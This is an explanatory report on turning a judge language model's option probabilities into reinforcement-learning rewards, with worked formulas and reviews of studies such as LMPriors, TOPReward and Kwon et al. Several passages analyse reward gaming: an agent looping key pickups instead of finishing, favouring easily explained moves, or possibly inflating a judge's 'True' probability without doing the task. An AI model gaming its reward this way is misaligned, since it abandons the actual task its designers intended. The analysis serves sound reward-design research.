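# Language-model option probabilities as rewards for reinforcement learning, and how the model's common sense can mislead the agent

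## Why an agent might be rewarded by a language model

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In many tasks the reward comes only at the end, which makes learning slow. One remedy uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. Researchers describe a step of the task to the model, offer it a few fixed answers such as "good" and "bad", and compute a reward from the probability the model assigns to each. Text contains much ordinary knowledge, such as that keys open doors, and this method passes some of it on to the agent. This knowledge does not hold in every environment, and where it fails the agent is rewarded for the wrong behaviour.

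### A robot, a key and a door

In a simple example, a robot is on a small grid with a key on one square and a locked door in the far wall. The robot earns a reward of 1 when the door opens and 0 at every other step.

The robot's control program is the agent, and the grid, the key and the door make up its environment. At each step the agent observes the state, which consists of where the robot stands, which way it faces and whether it holds the key. It then chooses an action, which can be turning left, turning right, moving forward, picking something up or using the key. The environment returns a new state and a reward. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. The reward from the environment itself is called the task reward.

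The agent's aim is to maximise the return, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of the field, give the usual definition:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here R is the reward at each later step and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Discounting favours policies that earn the same reward sooner. Suppose γ is 0.95 and opening the door earns a reward of 1. At the start, a policy that opens the door on the tenth step has a return of 0.95⁹, or about 0.63, while one that opens it on the twentieth has a return of about 0.38.

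Researchers use a task very similar to this one as a benchmark. In the Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, the agent must fetch the key, unlock the door and walk to a green goal square. It receives a reward only for reaching the square. The reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), so an agent that succeeds in half the allowed steps receives 0.55, and one that fails receives 0. The Farama Foundation describes the environment as difficult for classical algorithms because its reward is sparse.

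### Sparse and dense rewards

A sparse reward arrives rarely, and an untrained agent has to find it by acting more or less at random before it can learn from it. If the shortest solution takes ten actions and the agent has five to choose from at each step, random choice produces that exact sequence about once in 9.8 million (5¹⁰) attempts. Longer routes also open the door, so the real odds are better, but they worsen quickly as the grid grows.

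The agent learns nothing from its failed attempts. REINFORCE, one of the simplest learning algorithms, makes each action more or less likely in proportion to the return that followed it, so a return of zero changes nothing. A robot that carries the key to the door and then turns away therefore learns no more than one that spins in a corner. Even after the first success, the agent needs many more to tell useful moves from wasted ones, because both came before the reward. Researchers call this difficulty credit assignment.

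A dense reward arrives at every step or nearly every step. If the robot also earns 0.1 for picking up the key, one long search becomes two shorter ones, because a robot moving at random reaches the key much sooner than it opens the door. Designers add extra rewards like this, called shaping bonuses, to the task reward to speed up learning.

Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much such a bonus can help in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. They set 15 tasks in which the agent earned 1 for reaching a goal position and 0 otherwise. After 500,000 steps of training, an agent with only this reward had completed 903 successful episodes on average. An agent that also received a language-based bonus at each step reached the same count after about 358,000 steps and finished with 1,529. Goyal and colleagues report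 this as a 60% improvement, although their own counts give 69%. The agent with the bonus learned significantly faster on 11 of the 15 tasks and significantly more slowly on one.

A badly designed bonus can give the agent a higher return for never finishing the task than for finishing it. Suppose the robot can also drop the key, has no time limit and earns 0.1 at every pick-up. Picking up and dropping the key forever, without opening the door, gives a return of 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.95²), or about 1.03. Picking it up once and opening the door ten steps later gives about 0.70. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) lists unintended behaviour and inefficient exploration among the results of poorly designed rewards.

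So somebody has to work out which steps to reward and by how much. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) notes that for complex tasks this usually takes a lot of manual trial and error. A language model might supply some of that judgement. *LMPriors* (Choi, Cundy and colleagues, 2022) also uses the example of a key, and says that a common-sense reward should be positive when a puzzle-solving agent collects one. That reward suits the robot above, but it would mislead the agent in a building where the key fits no door or where lifting it sets off a trap.

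### From a prompt to option probabilities

The model that supplies the reward, called the judge model, is usually frozen, meaning that its parameters stay fixed while the agent learns. If the judge model handles only text, the designer must write a procedure that turns the raw state at each step into a sentence such as "The robot picked up the key." A vision-language model can take a picture or a video instead.

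Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text that the model receives is the prompt. For every token in its vocabulary, the model computes a number called a logit, which is higher the better that token fits as the next one. As *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) sets out, these logits induce a probability distribution, from which the system draws the next token. The function that converts logits into probabilities is the softmax:

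$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where z_i is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1.

Suppose the prompt describes the robot picking up the key and ends with "This step was". If the logit is 4 for "good" and 2 for "bad", their exponentials are about 54.6 and 7.4. If the exponentials of the other tokens' logits add up to 38, the total is 100, and the model assigns a probability of about 0.55 to "good" and 0.07 to "bad". The remaining 0.38 goes to continuations such as "a" or "very", which are grammatical but useless as a judgement.

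Restricting the probabilities to a few options means discarding all other tokens and rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. "Good" then has a probability of 54.6 ÷ 62.0, or 0.88, and "bad" has 0.12. With two options, only the difference between their logits matters. If both logits were lower by 5, the model would assign less than 1% to "good" and about 0.1% to "bad", but rescaling would still give 0.88 and 0.12. The restricted probabilities can therefore be the same whether the model was likely to give one of the two answers or to write something else.

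Basing the reward on the judge model's option probabilities instead of its sampled answer makes the reward graded and repeatable. It is graded because a step where "good" has probability 0.88 earns more than one where it has 0.55, even though "good" is the more likely answer in both cases. It is repeatable because it doesn't depend on which token the system samples. The judgement can still be wrong, because the probabilities reflect the model's prior, which is what its training leads it to expect before it has seen how this environment works.

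In this report, an "option" is always an answer choice, such as "good", "yes" or a score of 7, and the option probability is the probability that the judge model assigns to it. The word has another meaning in reinforcement learning. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) uses it for a skill that lasts several steps, such as opening a door by reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it. Such a skill has a policy, a rule for when it may start and a rule for when it ends.

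### Other rewards from AI models

Rewarding an agent with option probabilities is a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, in which a model's judgements replace human ones. The term comes from the training of language models. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers. Developers then train a separate network, the reward model, to give the preferred answers higher scores, and those scores become the agent's reward. In RLAIF an AI model does the judging, which saves the cost of human annotators. When a language model is trained this way, it is the agent and its actions are tokens. Yang and colleagues point out that its reward typically arrives only when the answer is complete, so it faces a form of the robot's problem.

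An AI model can supply reward in five main ways:

- Option probabilities. The judge model receives a description of the step and a fixed set of answers, and a formula turns the probabilities of those answers into a number.
- A written score. The judge model writes out a figure, for instance that the robot has completed 70% of its task, and the training program reads the figure from the text.
- Preferences distilled into a reward model. An AI model compares pairs of attempts, and developers train a second network on the results. That network then scores each new step.
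- Program code. A language model writes a reward function, perhaps one that pays 0.2 once the robot holds the key, and the computer runs it with no further judgement from the model.
- Image-text similarity. A model converts the camera image and a phrase such as "an open door" into two lists of numbers, and the reward is higher the more closely they match.

They differ in cost, in the access to the model that they require and in the ways they go wrong.

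### From LEARN to video-language models

In 2019, Goyal and colleagues tested LEARN (LanguagE-Action Reward Network), which judged the agent's actions with a small trained network rather than a general-purpose language model. They cut recordings of human play into 2,708 three-second clips, paid online workers to describe them, and trained the network on 6,870 of the descriptions. The network received an instruction, such as to jump over the skull while going left, and a count of how often the agent had used each action. It did not receive images of the screen. It output one probability for RELATED and one for UNRELATED, and the agent's bonus depended on the change in the difference between them.

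Larger language models made that special training unnecessary. Choi and colleagues prompted GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, with a few worked examples and three options (good, neutral and bad). They tested the method on a grid where a robot had to reach a goal on an island without entering the water, although the task reward included no penalty for getting wet. They turned GPT-3's answers into a bonus for each of four distances from the water, from −1 in the water to 0.95 far from it. Over ten runs, the agent entered the water an average of 8,278 times during training without the bonus and 2,917 times with it. Both versions eventually found the best route, so the bonus reduced accidents during training but did not improve the final route. The prompt also stated that the robot was not waterproof, so GPT-3 had little to infer.

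By 2026 much of this work had moved to robots and video. Some groups again train models to provide rewards. *ProcVLM* (2026), for example, compares its own reward model with Robometer, a video-language model trained on labels of progress and success and on comparisons between recordings. In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) instead use a model without further training. They show it a video of a robot arm, state that the video shows the arm completing a given task, and use the logarithm of the probability of the answer "True" as the reward. They tested this reward on recorded movements and used it to weight examples for a robot to imitate, so their results do not show what happens when an agent learns from such a reward by trial and error.

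*BALAR* (2026) applies a related idea to medical questions, with a language model as the agent that questions a simulated patient. A frozen model estimates probabilities over a fixed list of clinical answers before and after each reply, and the agent gets a larger reward the more the reply narrows down the answers. The reward formula doesn't include the correct answer, so a question that makes the frozen model confident in a wrong answer can be rewarded as much as one that points it to the right answer.

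## Turning a judgement into a reward number

A judge model returns several probabilities, but a learning algorithm needs a single number for each step. The readout is the formula that turns the option probabilities into that number. Different readouts can train different behaviour, even with the same model and the same description. The question in the prompt and the answer words offered can also affect what the agent learns.

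### The island robot in full

Choi and colleagues' island robot is a good first example because they published the full procedure, including the whole prompt. The environment, Island Navigation, gives the robot's distance from the water, from 0 to 3 squares. They translated these distances into the phrases "in", "close to", "neither close nor far from" and "far from".

The prompt introduces a series of judgements about a navigation robot that is not waterproof. Three demonstrations follow, in which entering a blank square is neutral, entering one with a pit is bad and entering one with money is good. The last entry describes the robot entering a square at one of the four distances from water. It stops after the word "Judgment:", so the next token GPT-3 predicts is the judgement.

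Choi and colleagues gave "good" a value of 1, "neutral" 0 and "bad" −1, and averaged these values using GPT-3's probabilities. The agent's reward becomes:

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) + p(\text{good}) - p(\text{bad})$$

Here r(s,a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, and the rest is the bonus. "Neutral" and tokens outside the list add nothing. The bonus was −1 in the water, −0.3 close to it, 0.6 at the middle distance and 0.95 far from it. The description has only four versions, so four prompts cover every state the robot can be in.

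The agent was a DQN, a neural network that learns to estimate the return of each action, and each run lasted 100,000 steps. The bonus reduced the agent's entries into the water by 65% on average. The number of entries also varied much less from run to run, with a spread of ± 85 instead of ± 1,079.

GPT-3's scores reflect a little more than the rule in the prompt. A square beside the water is safe but carries a penalty of 0.3, as if the risk of falling in also counted. But the bonus doesn't depend on the goal, so a robot that paces far from the shore receives 0.95 per step without getting closer to finishing. The agent still found the best route. For tasks where it might not, Choi and colleagues suggest potential-based shaping, which a later section explains.

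### Five readouts

Suppose a judge model receives the sentence "The robot picked up the key" and assigns probability 0.48 to "good", 0.24 to "neutral" and 0.08 to "bad". The remaining 0.20 goes to other tokens. Dividing each of these three probabilities by their sum, 0.80, gives restricted probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

**Expected option value.** The designer chooses a value v for each option, multiplies it by the option's probability and adds up the results:

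$$r = \sum_i v_i \, p_i$$

With values of 1, 0 and −1, the reward is 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.5. The formula for the island robot leaves out the restriction and would give 0.48 − 0.08, or 0.40. If the leftover probability changes with the wording of the description, the unrestricted reward changes too, even when the balance between "good" and "bad" stays the same.

**Log-odds.** This readout compares two opposing options and ignores the rest:

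$$r = \log p(\text{good}) - \log p(\text{bad})$$

The example gives log(0.6 ÷ 0.1), or 1.79, using natural logarithms. Restriction makes no difference, because 0.48 ÷ 0.08 is also 6. Choi and colleagues used this formula outside reinforcement learning, to decide which variables would help predict breast cancer. They offered GPT-3 the options Y and N and kept the variables that scored above a threshold. Log-odds can mislead when there is a neutral option. If the probabilities were 0.06 for "good", 0.93 for "neutral" and 0.01 for "bad", the log-odds would still be 1.79, but the expected option value would fall to 0.05.

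**Log-probability of one affirmative token.** The designer picks a single answer, such as "good" or "True", and uses the logarithm of its probability:

$$r = \log p(\text{yes})$$

In the example, the log probability without restriction is log 0.48, or −0.73. The logarithm magnifies small changes in probability near zero. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01, for instance, increases the reward by 2.3. The reward is never positive, so an agent that receives it at every step lowers its total by continuing and has a reason to end the episode early.

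**Expected score.** The options can also be numbers on a scale, for instance from 1 to 10:

$$r = \sum_{s=1}^{10} s \, p(s)$$

When the options are numerical scores, each score serves as its own value, and the expected option value is the average of the scores weighted by their probabilities. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (Ji, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 1 to 5. In its example, a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to a score of 3 and 0.6 to a score of 4. The reward is 3.6, which the model could not have given by choosing a single whole-number score. A later section covers a form of RLAIF that uses a scale from 1 to 10.

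**Log-probability of the agent's action, compared with chance.** Here the options are the actions available to the agent. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, subtract the log-probability that a uniform random choice would give:

$$r = \log p(a_t) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

where a_t is the action the agent took and |𝒜| is the number of possible actions. The reward is positive if the model gives the action a higher probability than random guessing would.

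The table applies all five to the same probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For the expected score, the options are the numbers 10, 5 and 1. In the last row, the options are three actions, and the agent took the one with probability 0.6.

| Readout | Reward in the example | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Expected option value | 0.50 | −1 to 1 |
| Log-odds | 1.79 | no limit either way |
| Log-probability of "good", unrestricted | −0.73 | no lower limit, at most 0 |
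| Expected score | 7.6 | 1 to 10 |
| Log-probability of the action, compared with chance | 0.59 | no lower limit, at most 1.10 |

With only two options, expected value and log-odds rank single steps in the same order. But an agent adds up its rewards over many steps, and the totals can rank two routes differently. Suppose the first route has two steps that are each 0.7 "good" and 0.3 "bad", while the second has one step at 0.99 "good" and one at 0.3. Without discounting, the expected option values add up to 0.80 for the first route and 0.58 for the second. The log-odds add up to 1.69 and 3.75. The agent would therefore learn the first route with expected value and the second with log-odds. Log-odds give a large reward for near-certainty, so they suit a judge model whose confidence is reliable but are risky with one that is often confidently wrong.

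Designers can also make the probabilities more even before computing a reward from them. Ji and colleagues divide each logit by a temperature, although they leave it at 1 during training. A temperature of 2 would turn probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. The expected option value would fall from 0.5 to 0.28, and the log-odds would halve.

### Good steps and likely actions

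Asking the model "Is this step good?" and asking it "How likely is this action?" can produce similar-looking probabilities, but using them as rewards encourages different behaviour. Suppose the robot is at the door with the key and the prompt ends with "The robot's next action is". A high probability for "use the key" means that text about keys and doors often continues that way. If the door has two locks, going back for a second key is a good action but an unlikely one. Walking forward along a corridor is likely at almost any time, even when the door is behind the robot.

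Liu and colleagues use likelihood more narrowly, to judge which action caused a change. Their agent is a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which also acts as its own judge, so training the agent also trains the judge. After each action, the model receives its own descriptions of the situation before and after, and scores how likely each possible action is to have caused the change. The reward is higher if the action the agent took is also the best explanation of what happened. Pushing against a wall gets little reward because nothing changes that would identify the action.

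Their worked example shows that a logarithmic reward can penalise the agent far more than it can reward it. The agent moved right, but the model scored the four directions as −1 for up, −5 for down, 5 for left and −5 for right. A softmax over these scores gives "right" a probability of about 0.000045, and the reward is about −8.6. The most the agent can earn with four actions is log 4, or 1.39, so one such penalty cancels six of the largest possible rewards. Scaling the reward down to limit these penalties makes the positive rewards too small to guide the agent.

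Liu and colleagues therefore preferred a different formula, which subtracts the highest score among the other actions from the score of the agent's action and divides the result by the width of the scale. It gives −1 in the same example. In FrozenLake, a grid with hazards, the logarithmic reward led to a success rate of about 0.53, and their formula did better. The scores come from token logits in the main text, but in the appendix the model writes them as whole numbers from −5 to 5, so the "probability" there comes from a written score and is not the model's own option probability.

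The experiments also show that an action can be easy to explain without being useful. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the agent succeeded in 58% of attempts when this reward had a moderate weight. With a weight of 0.5, the rate fell to 29% because the agent learned to favour easily explained moves over solving the puzzle. The model also has to infer its past actions without seeing them. When it could look them up in the conversation, it could simply copy them, and the success rate was 39%, compared with 41% for an agent trained without this reward.

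### TOPReward and the probability of "True"

TOPReward, the robot-video method of Chen and colleagues, asks about completion, a question that lies closer to the task itself. After the video and the statement that it shows the robot completing the instruction, the prompt asks whether the statement is true and ends with "The answer is:". The reward at time t is:

$$r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid \text{video up to } t, \text{instruction})$$

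Chen and colleagues track progress through a recording by scoring it from the start to each of several evenly spaced points, so each point on the curve takes one run of the model. The raw score uses only what has happened so far, so a robot could in principle receive it while moving. For their progress curves, they rescale the scores so that the lowest in each video becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This requires the finished recording and hides failure, since even a failed attempt reaches 1 at its highest-scoring point.

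They compared TOPReward with GVL (Generative Value Learning), a method in which the model writes its scores as text. GVL shows a model the frames of a video in shuffled order and asks for a completion percentage for each. They measured success by the rank correlation between the frames' order in time and their scores. It is 1 if the scores rise throughout, about 0 if they have no relation to time and −1 if they fall throughout. The table gives the results on 33 collections of robot recordings, with 20 recordings from each.

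| Judge model | GVL | TOPReward |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B (open) | −0.019 | 0.525 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (open) | 0.218 | 0.874 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 0.572 | 0.430 |

Robometer, the specially trained reward model, scored 0.838 on the same recordings. On a second set of 497 successful recordings, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.316 with GVL and 0.942 with TOPReward. The open models evidently contained information about progress that their written percentages did not reflect. Written scores worked better with Gemini, so TOPReward's advantage depends on the model and on how the model can be accessed.

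All the recordings show successful attempts, so a reward that ignored the video and increased with time would get a perfect rank correlation of 1. Chen and colleagues therefore also paired 150 successful videos with instructions from other tasks, a change that would not affect a reward based only on time. The average reward was −1.68 with the correct instruction and −5.04 with the wrong one. These averages correspond to probabilities for "True" of about 0.19 and 0.0065, so the first is about 29 times the second.

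A related test scored videos of 20 tasks against all 20 instructions and rescaled the resulting table so that each row and column added up to 1. The correct pairs averaged 0.42 with Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.149 with Robometer, compared with 0.05 by chance. However, instructions from other tasks may mention objects that never appear in the video, which makes these mismatches easier to reject than a failed attempt at the right task.

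Chen and colleagues separately tested how well a score could distinguish 150 successful attempts from 129 failed ones. They reported ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. It was 0.939 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.965 for the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, compared with 0.930 for Robometer and 0.728 for GVL. For the Qwen models, they put two measures on a common scale and added them. The first was how much the log-odds of "True" against "False" rose between the first three and the last three portions of the video. The second was the log-odds of "Yes" against "No" for the whole video. Because these results are for the combined score, an agent that receives only log p(True) might not get an equally reliable signal.

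The trials on real robots used weighted imitation, not online reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues collected 50 demonstrations for each of six tasks and trained a robot policy to copy them, giving some steps more weight than others. The weight depends on how much the reward rose during the step:

$$w_k = \min\{\exp(0.2\,(r_k - r_{k-1})),\ 2\}$$

If the log-probability rises by 2, the step counts 1.49 times as much as one with no change, and if it falls by 2, the step counts 0.67 times as much. No step has a negative weight. Each task had 10 trials, with partial credit for incomplete attempts. Weighted imitation scored higher than ordinary imitation on all six tasks, for example 10 instead of 7 for placing a doll in a box and 3 instead of 2 for placing a toy car in one. In total, weighted imitation scored 40.7 out of 60 and ordinary imitation 28.7.

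That is encouraging, although there were only 10 trials per task. An agent that learned from TOPReward by trial and error might discover movements that raise the probability of "True" without completing the task. Weighted imitation gives the agent no opportunity to discover such movements.

Chen and colleagues also tried scoring the instruction itself. They ended the prompt before the instruction and added up the log-probabilities of its words:

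$$r_t = \sum_i \log p(\text{word}_i \mid \text{video up to } t, \text{earlier words})$$

Strictly, the sum is over the instruction's tokens. The instruction was expected to become more predictable as the robot carried it out, but this approach worked less well. The proposed explanation is that an object in the video makes its name more likely whatever the robot does with it. If the task is to peel an apple, the word "apple" scores highly as soon as an apple appears, peeled or not. A question with a one-word answer puts the whole judgement into a single token.

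### Whole score distributions

A judge model that writes a score of 4 may have given 4 nearly all the probability, or it may have split the probability between 3 and 4. The expected score reflects this difference. Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps in *Z-Reward*. They used reinforcement learning to train vision-language models to rate AI-generated images from 1 to 5 for realism, aesthetics, physical plausibility and fit with the prompt. The closer a model's rating was to a human one, the higher its reward. In one version, the training program took the rating from the model's text, and in the other it calculated the expected score from the probabilities. All other settings were the same.

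The expected score gave better agreement with human preferences under both training algorithms tested. One was GRPO, which samples several answers to the same question and rewards each according to how far it is above or below the group's average. If two answers have expected scores of 3.8 and 4.2, the model may write "4" for both. They then get the same reward, and comparing them gives GRPO no training signal. With expected scores, the answer closer to the human rating gets a higher reward, so if the human rating is 4.5, the second answer gets more.

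This extra precision is useful only if the small differences mean something. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so for a pair of answers it treats expected scores of 3.99 and 4.01 almost exactly like 3.8 and 4.2. It therefore amplifies small differences even when they come from an accident of wording.

Ji and colleagues found a similar benefit for mathematical proofs. Their judge model rates proposed steps in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. It writes a critique and then whole-number scores from 1 to 5, but the reward comes from the expected score. On 400 test records, it ranked a correct step above a flawed one in 84.6% of pairs, compared with 78.5% for a model whose scores came from its text. However, the first model also had extra training to bring its expected scores close to the annotators' fractional ones, so the comparison doesn't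 separate the effect of the readout from that of the training. Jin and colleagues' experiment is the cleaner test. Ji and colleagues did not use their scores to train an agent.

Jin and colleagues used their reward to improve an image generator. In a blind comparison on 400 prompts, annotators preferred the new images to the old ones, and the share of wins exceeded the share of losses by 41.3 percentage points. The generator could learn directly from the reward's gradient, which shows how each small change in an image would alter its score. A robot in a grid world has no such gradient because it receives the reward only after it has acted.

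### Technical traps

Several practical details can change the reward without any change in the agent's behaviour.

**Options with several tokens.** A model's next-token probabilities cover only the first token of each option. Some models split 10 into "1" and "0", so on a scale from 1 to 10 the best and the worst score begin with the same token. Suppose a model assigns 0.5 to a score of 9 and 0.5 to a score of 10. The expected score should be 9.5, but a program that reads the token "1" as a score of 1 calculates 5. The correct probability of a longer option is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

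$$p(\text{option}) = \prod_k p(\text{token}_k \mid \text{prompt}, \text{earlier tokens})$$

If the option "10" is split into two tokens, its probability is the probability of "1" times the probability that "0" comes next. Options with one token each, such as the digits from 1 to 5, are usually easier to use. When Choi and colleagues had two options that began with the same words, they moved the shared words to the end of the prompt so that the options differed from the next token.

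The program must also read the probabilities at the right position. In the structured output of Ji and colleagues, the score follows a field name, a quotation mark and a colon, so the program needs the probabilities the model computes just before the digit. A program that is one position off would read the probabilities for a comma or a quotation mark, and restricting them to the five digits would still produce a plausible-looking score.

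Synonyms can split the probability of a judgement. Suppose a model assigns 0.30 to "good", 0.25 to "great", 0.15 to "fine" and 0.20 to "bad". If the only options are "good" (scored +1) and "bad" (scored −1), rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1 gives 0.6 and 0.4, and the expected option value is 0.2. If the designer counts all three favourable words as "good", the probabilities become 0.78 and 0.22, and the value rises to 0.56. The first method undervalues the step because it counts only one of the three favourable words. Differences in capital letters or in a space before the word can have the same effect, because "Good" and "good" are usually separate tokens.

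The designer can add up the probabilities of each answer's variants, or list the permitted answers in the prompt and show them in demonstrations. In another experiment by Choi and colleagues, all the demonstrations used the same answer format, and GPT-3 put nearly all its probability on tokens that fitted that format. Recording the options' total probability before excluding other tokens also helps, since a low total suggests that the model was about to write something else.

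Some answer words also work better than others. Chen and colleagues chose "True" because its probability differed more between successful and failed videos than any other token's did. The method needs no training, but this comparison requires some videos with known outcomes.

If the options are "A: good" and "B: bad", a model may favour the letter A, or whichever option comes first, regardless of the step it is judging. Suppose this preference adds 1 to the log-odds of "good". If the two answers would otherwise be equally likely, "good" then gets a probability of 0.73 instead of 0.50.

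The designer can reduce the model's preference for a position or label by asking twice, with the options swapped, and averaging the log-odds. If the true log-odds are 1 and the preference adds 1 in one order and subtracts 1 in the other, the two prompts give 2 and 0, which average to 1. The preference cancels exactly only if it is equally strong in both orders. The designer can also measure it with a prompt that contains no real content, a method covered in the next section. A constant preference leaves the ranking of single steps unchanged, but it adds the same amount to the reward at every step. Over 100 steps, a surplus of 0.1 adds up to 10 before discounting, so an agent could gain more by prolonging the episode than by finishing it.

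**Chat templates.** Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Adding these markers to a prompt can change the probabilities considerably. When Chen and colleagues added them, the average rank correlation fell from 0.945 to 0.500 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.652 to 0.523 for Molmo2-8B. On recordings of two-armed robots, Qwen's fell from 0.947 to 0.269. This is probably because the markers lead the model to begin a new reply, perhaps with "The" or "Yes", but the method needs it to finish the sentence "The answer is:". Google's interface for Gemini always adds such markers, which Chen and colleagues suggest partly explains Gemini's weaker result.

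**Interfaces that hide probabilities.** Some companies show users a model's text but not its probabilities, or show probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. The designer can then estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. With 100 samples and a true probability of 0.6, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.05, and halving that error takes four times as many samples. Rare answers are a bigger problem when the reward uses the logarithm of a probability. An option with a probability of 0.001 will be missing from 100 samples about nine times out of ten, which makes its estimated probability zero and the logarithm minus infinity. The expected option value is safer because a missing rare answer hardly changes it.

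**Reasoning before the answer.** Many models perform better if they write out their reasoning first, but this affects the meaning of the option probabilities. Once the model has written "so this step was clearly helpful", the next word is nearly certain to be "good", however doubtful the case was at the start. The uncertainty has moved from the answer to the choice of reasoning:

$$p(\text{good}) = \sum_{c} p(c)\, p(\text{good} \mid c)$$

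where c stands for each chain of reasoning the model might write. Suppose six chains out of ten lead to "good" with probability 0.99, and the other four lead to "bad" with the same certainty. A single run gives either 0.99 or 0.01, while the average over all ten is about 0.60. The graded reward has become close to a coin toss, and the agent may receive opposite rewards for the same step.

Ji and colleagues noticed that random sampling sometimes changed the critique and the scores that followed, so they have the model always choose the most likely token. This makes the reward repeatable, but it still depends on a single chain of reasoning. Averaging over several chains would restore the reward's gradation but take more computation.

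Jin and colleagues use a second model to avoid generating reasoning for every score. A teacher with 27 billion parameters reasons about each image before scoring it, and a student with 9 billion learns to reproduce the teacher's score probabilities without writing any reasoning. The teacher's scores matched human preferences on 89.6% of image pairs, and the student's on 88.6%. A 9-billion-parameter model trained to do its own reasoning reached 84.0% and generated about 750 tokens per score, compared with one for the student.

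## How examples in the prompt change the judgement

A demonstration is a worked example in the judge model's prompt that shows a situation and the judgement the designer wants. Demonstrations change the option probabilities without training the judge model, so they are an easy way to adapt it to a new environment. They matter most where common sense is wrong. For example, if lifting the key sets off a trap, a few lines in the prompt have to outweigh what the model learned about keys from its training text.

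### What a demonstration can convey

Suppose the designer adds this line to the key robot's prompt: "The robot picked up the key and the floor opened beneath it. Judgement: bad." The line shows that "bad" is one of the options and that the answer is a single word after "Judgement:". It also sets the standard that the fall counts for more than the key, and it gives the model a fact about this building that it could not otherwise have inferred.

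Models readily pick up the answer options and format from examples in the prompt. In one of Choi and colleagues' experiments, described in the previous section, GPT-3 put nearly all its probability on answers in the demonstrated format. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, labelled their examples "Yes" or "No" and found that GPT-3 rarely answered with anything else.

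It is less certain whether models also learn the standard of judgement from the labels. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) reports that performance hardly changed when Min and colleagues (2022) gave the examples random labels. The models apparently relied on their prior to make the judgement. So a judge model that scores ordinary steps correctly may not be using the labels in its prompt, and the designer finds out only when a step defies common sense.

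### Three games with a yes-or-no judge

Kwon and colleagues ran an early test of using prompts to produce rewards. After each game, their program sent GPT-3 a description of the task, the user's goal (given as a few examples or a short description), an account of what the agent had done, and a question about whether this met the goal. The agent received a reward of 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No". The program read these answers from GPT-3's text output, and they left the use of word probabilities to future work.

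The researchers measured how often the reward was correct (labelling accuracy) and how often the trained agent did what the user wanted (agent accuracy). For comparison, they trained a small neural network on the same examples used in the prompt and used its predictions as the reward.

In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other, here the agent, accepts or rejects the offer. If the agent rejects it, both players get nothing. The user might, for instance, want the agent to reject any offer below 30% of the money. With ten labelled examples, GPT-3 and the small network did about equally well. With a single example and a short explanation, only GPT-3 remained accurate. Removing the explanation lowered GPT-3's labelling accuracy by 32% on average and the agent's accuracy by 29%.

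In the prompt that Kwon and colleagues print, the explanation states that the player would receive 22 cents, which is less than 3 dollars out of 10. This reveals the 30% threshold, which nobody could work out from one rejected offer. GPT-3 was therefore applying a stated rule more than generalising from an example.

The second game was a negotiation of up to 100 steps in which the agent and a partner divided books, hats and balls. The user wanted the agent to negotiate in a particular style, such as stubborn or competitive, and the prompt contained three examples with explanations. The resulting agents were 46% more accurate on average than those trained with the small network, and 4% less accurate than those trained with the correct reward. For the stubborn style, GPT-3's labelling accuracy was 0.97 with the original prompt. It averaged 0.93 with other example negotiations and 0.91 with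 synonyms for "stubborn", but 0.79 when Kwon and colleagues changed or removed the explanations.

The remaining test used four small two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and gave GPT-3 no examples. The prompt named a goal, such as equal rewards for both players, and asked the model to define it and reason step by step. Naming the goal raised labelling accuracy by 48% on average over a prompt that named none. When Kwon and colleagues scrambled the games so that familiar moves had unfamiliar payoffs, the improvement was 36%. They suspect that GPT-3 had seen the standard versions in training. They didn't run any game both with and without examples, so their results do not show how much examples add to a good description.

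Labelling accuracy turned out to be a poor guide to agent accuracy, in both directions:

- In the two-player games, GPT-3 sometimes missed one of several correct outcomes. The agent needed only one, so it still reached perfect accuracy for two of the four goals.
- For the "versatile" negotiating style, the small network predicted "No" 96% of the time. About 70% of the agent's negotiations really did deserve a "No", so the network's labelling accuracy was similar to GPT-3's. But the agent hardly ever received a reward, and it learned much less.
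- GPT-2, a much smaller model, labelled negotiations 15% less accurately than GPT-3, while its agents were 49% less accurate.

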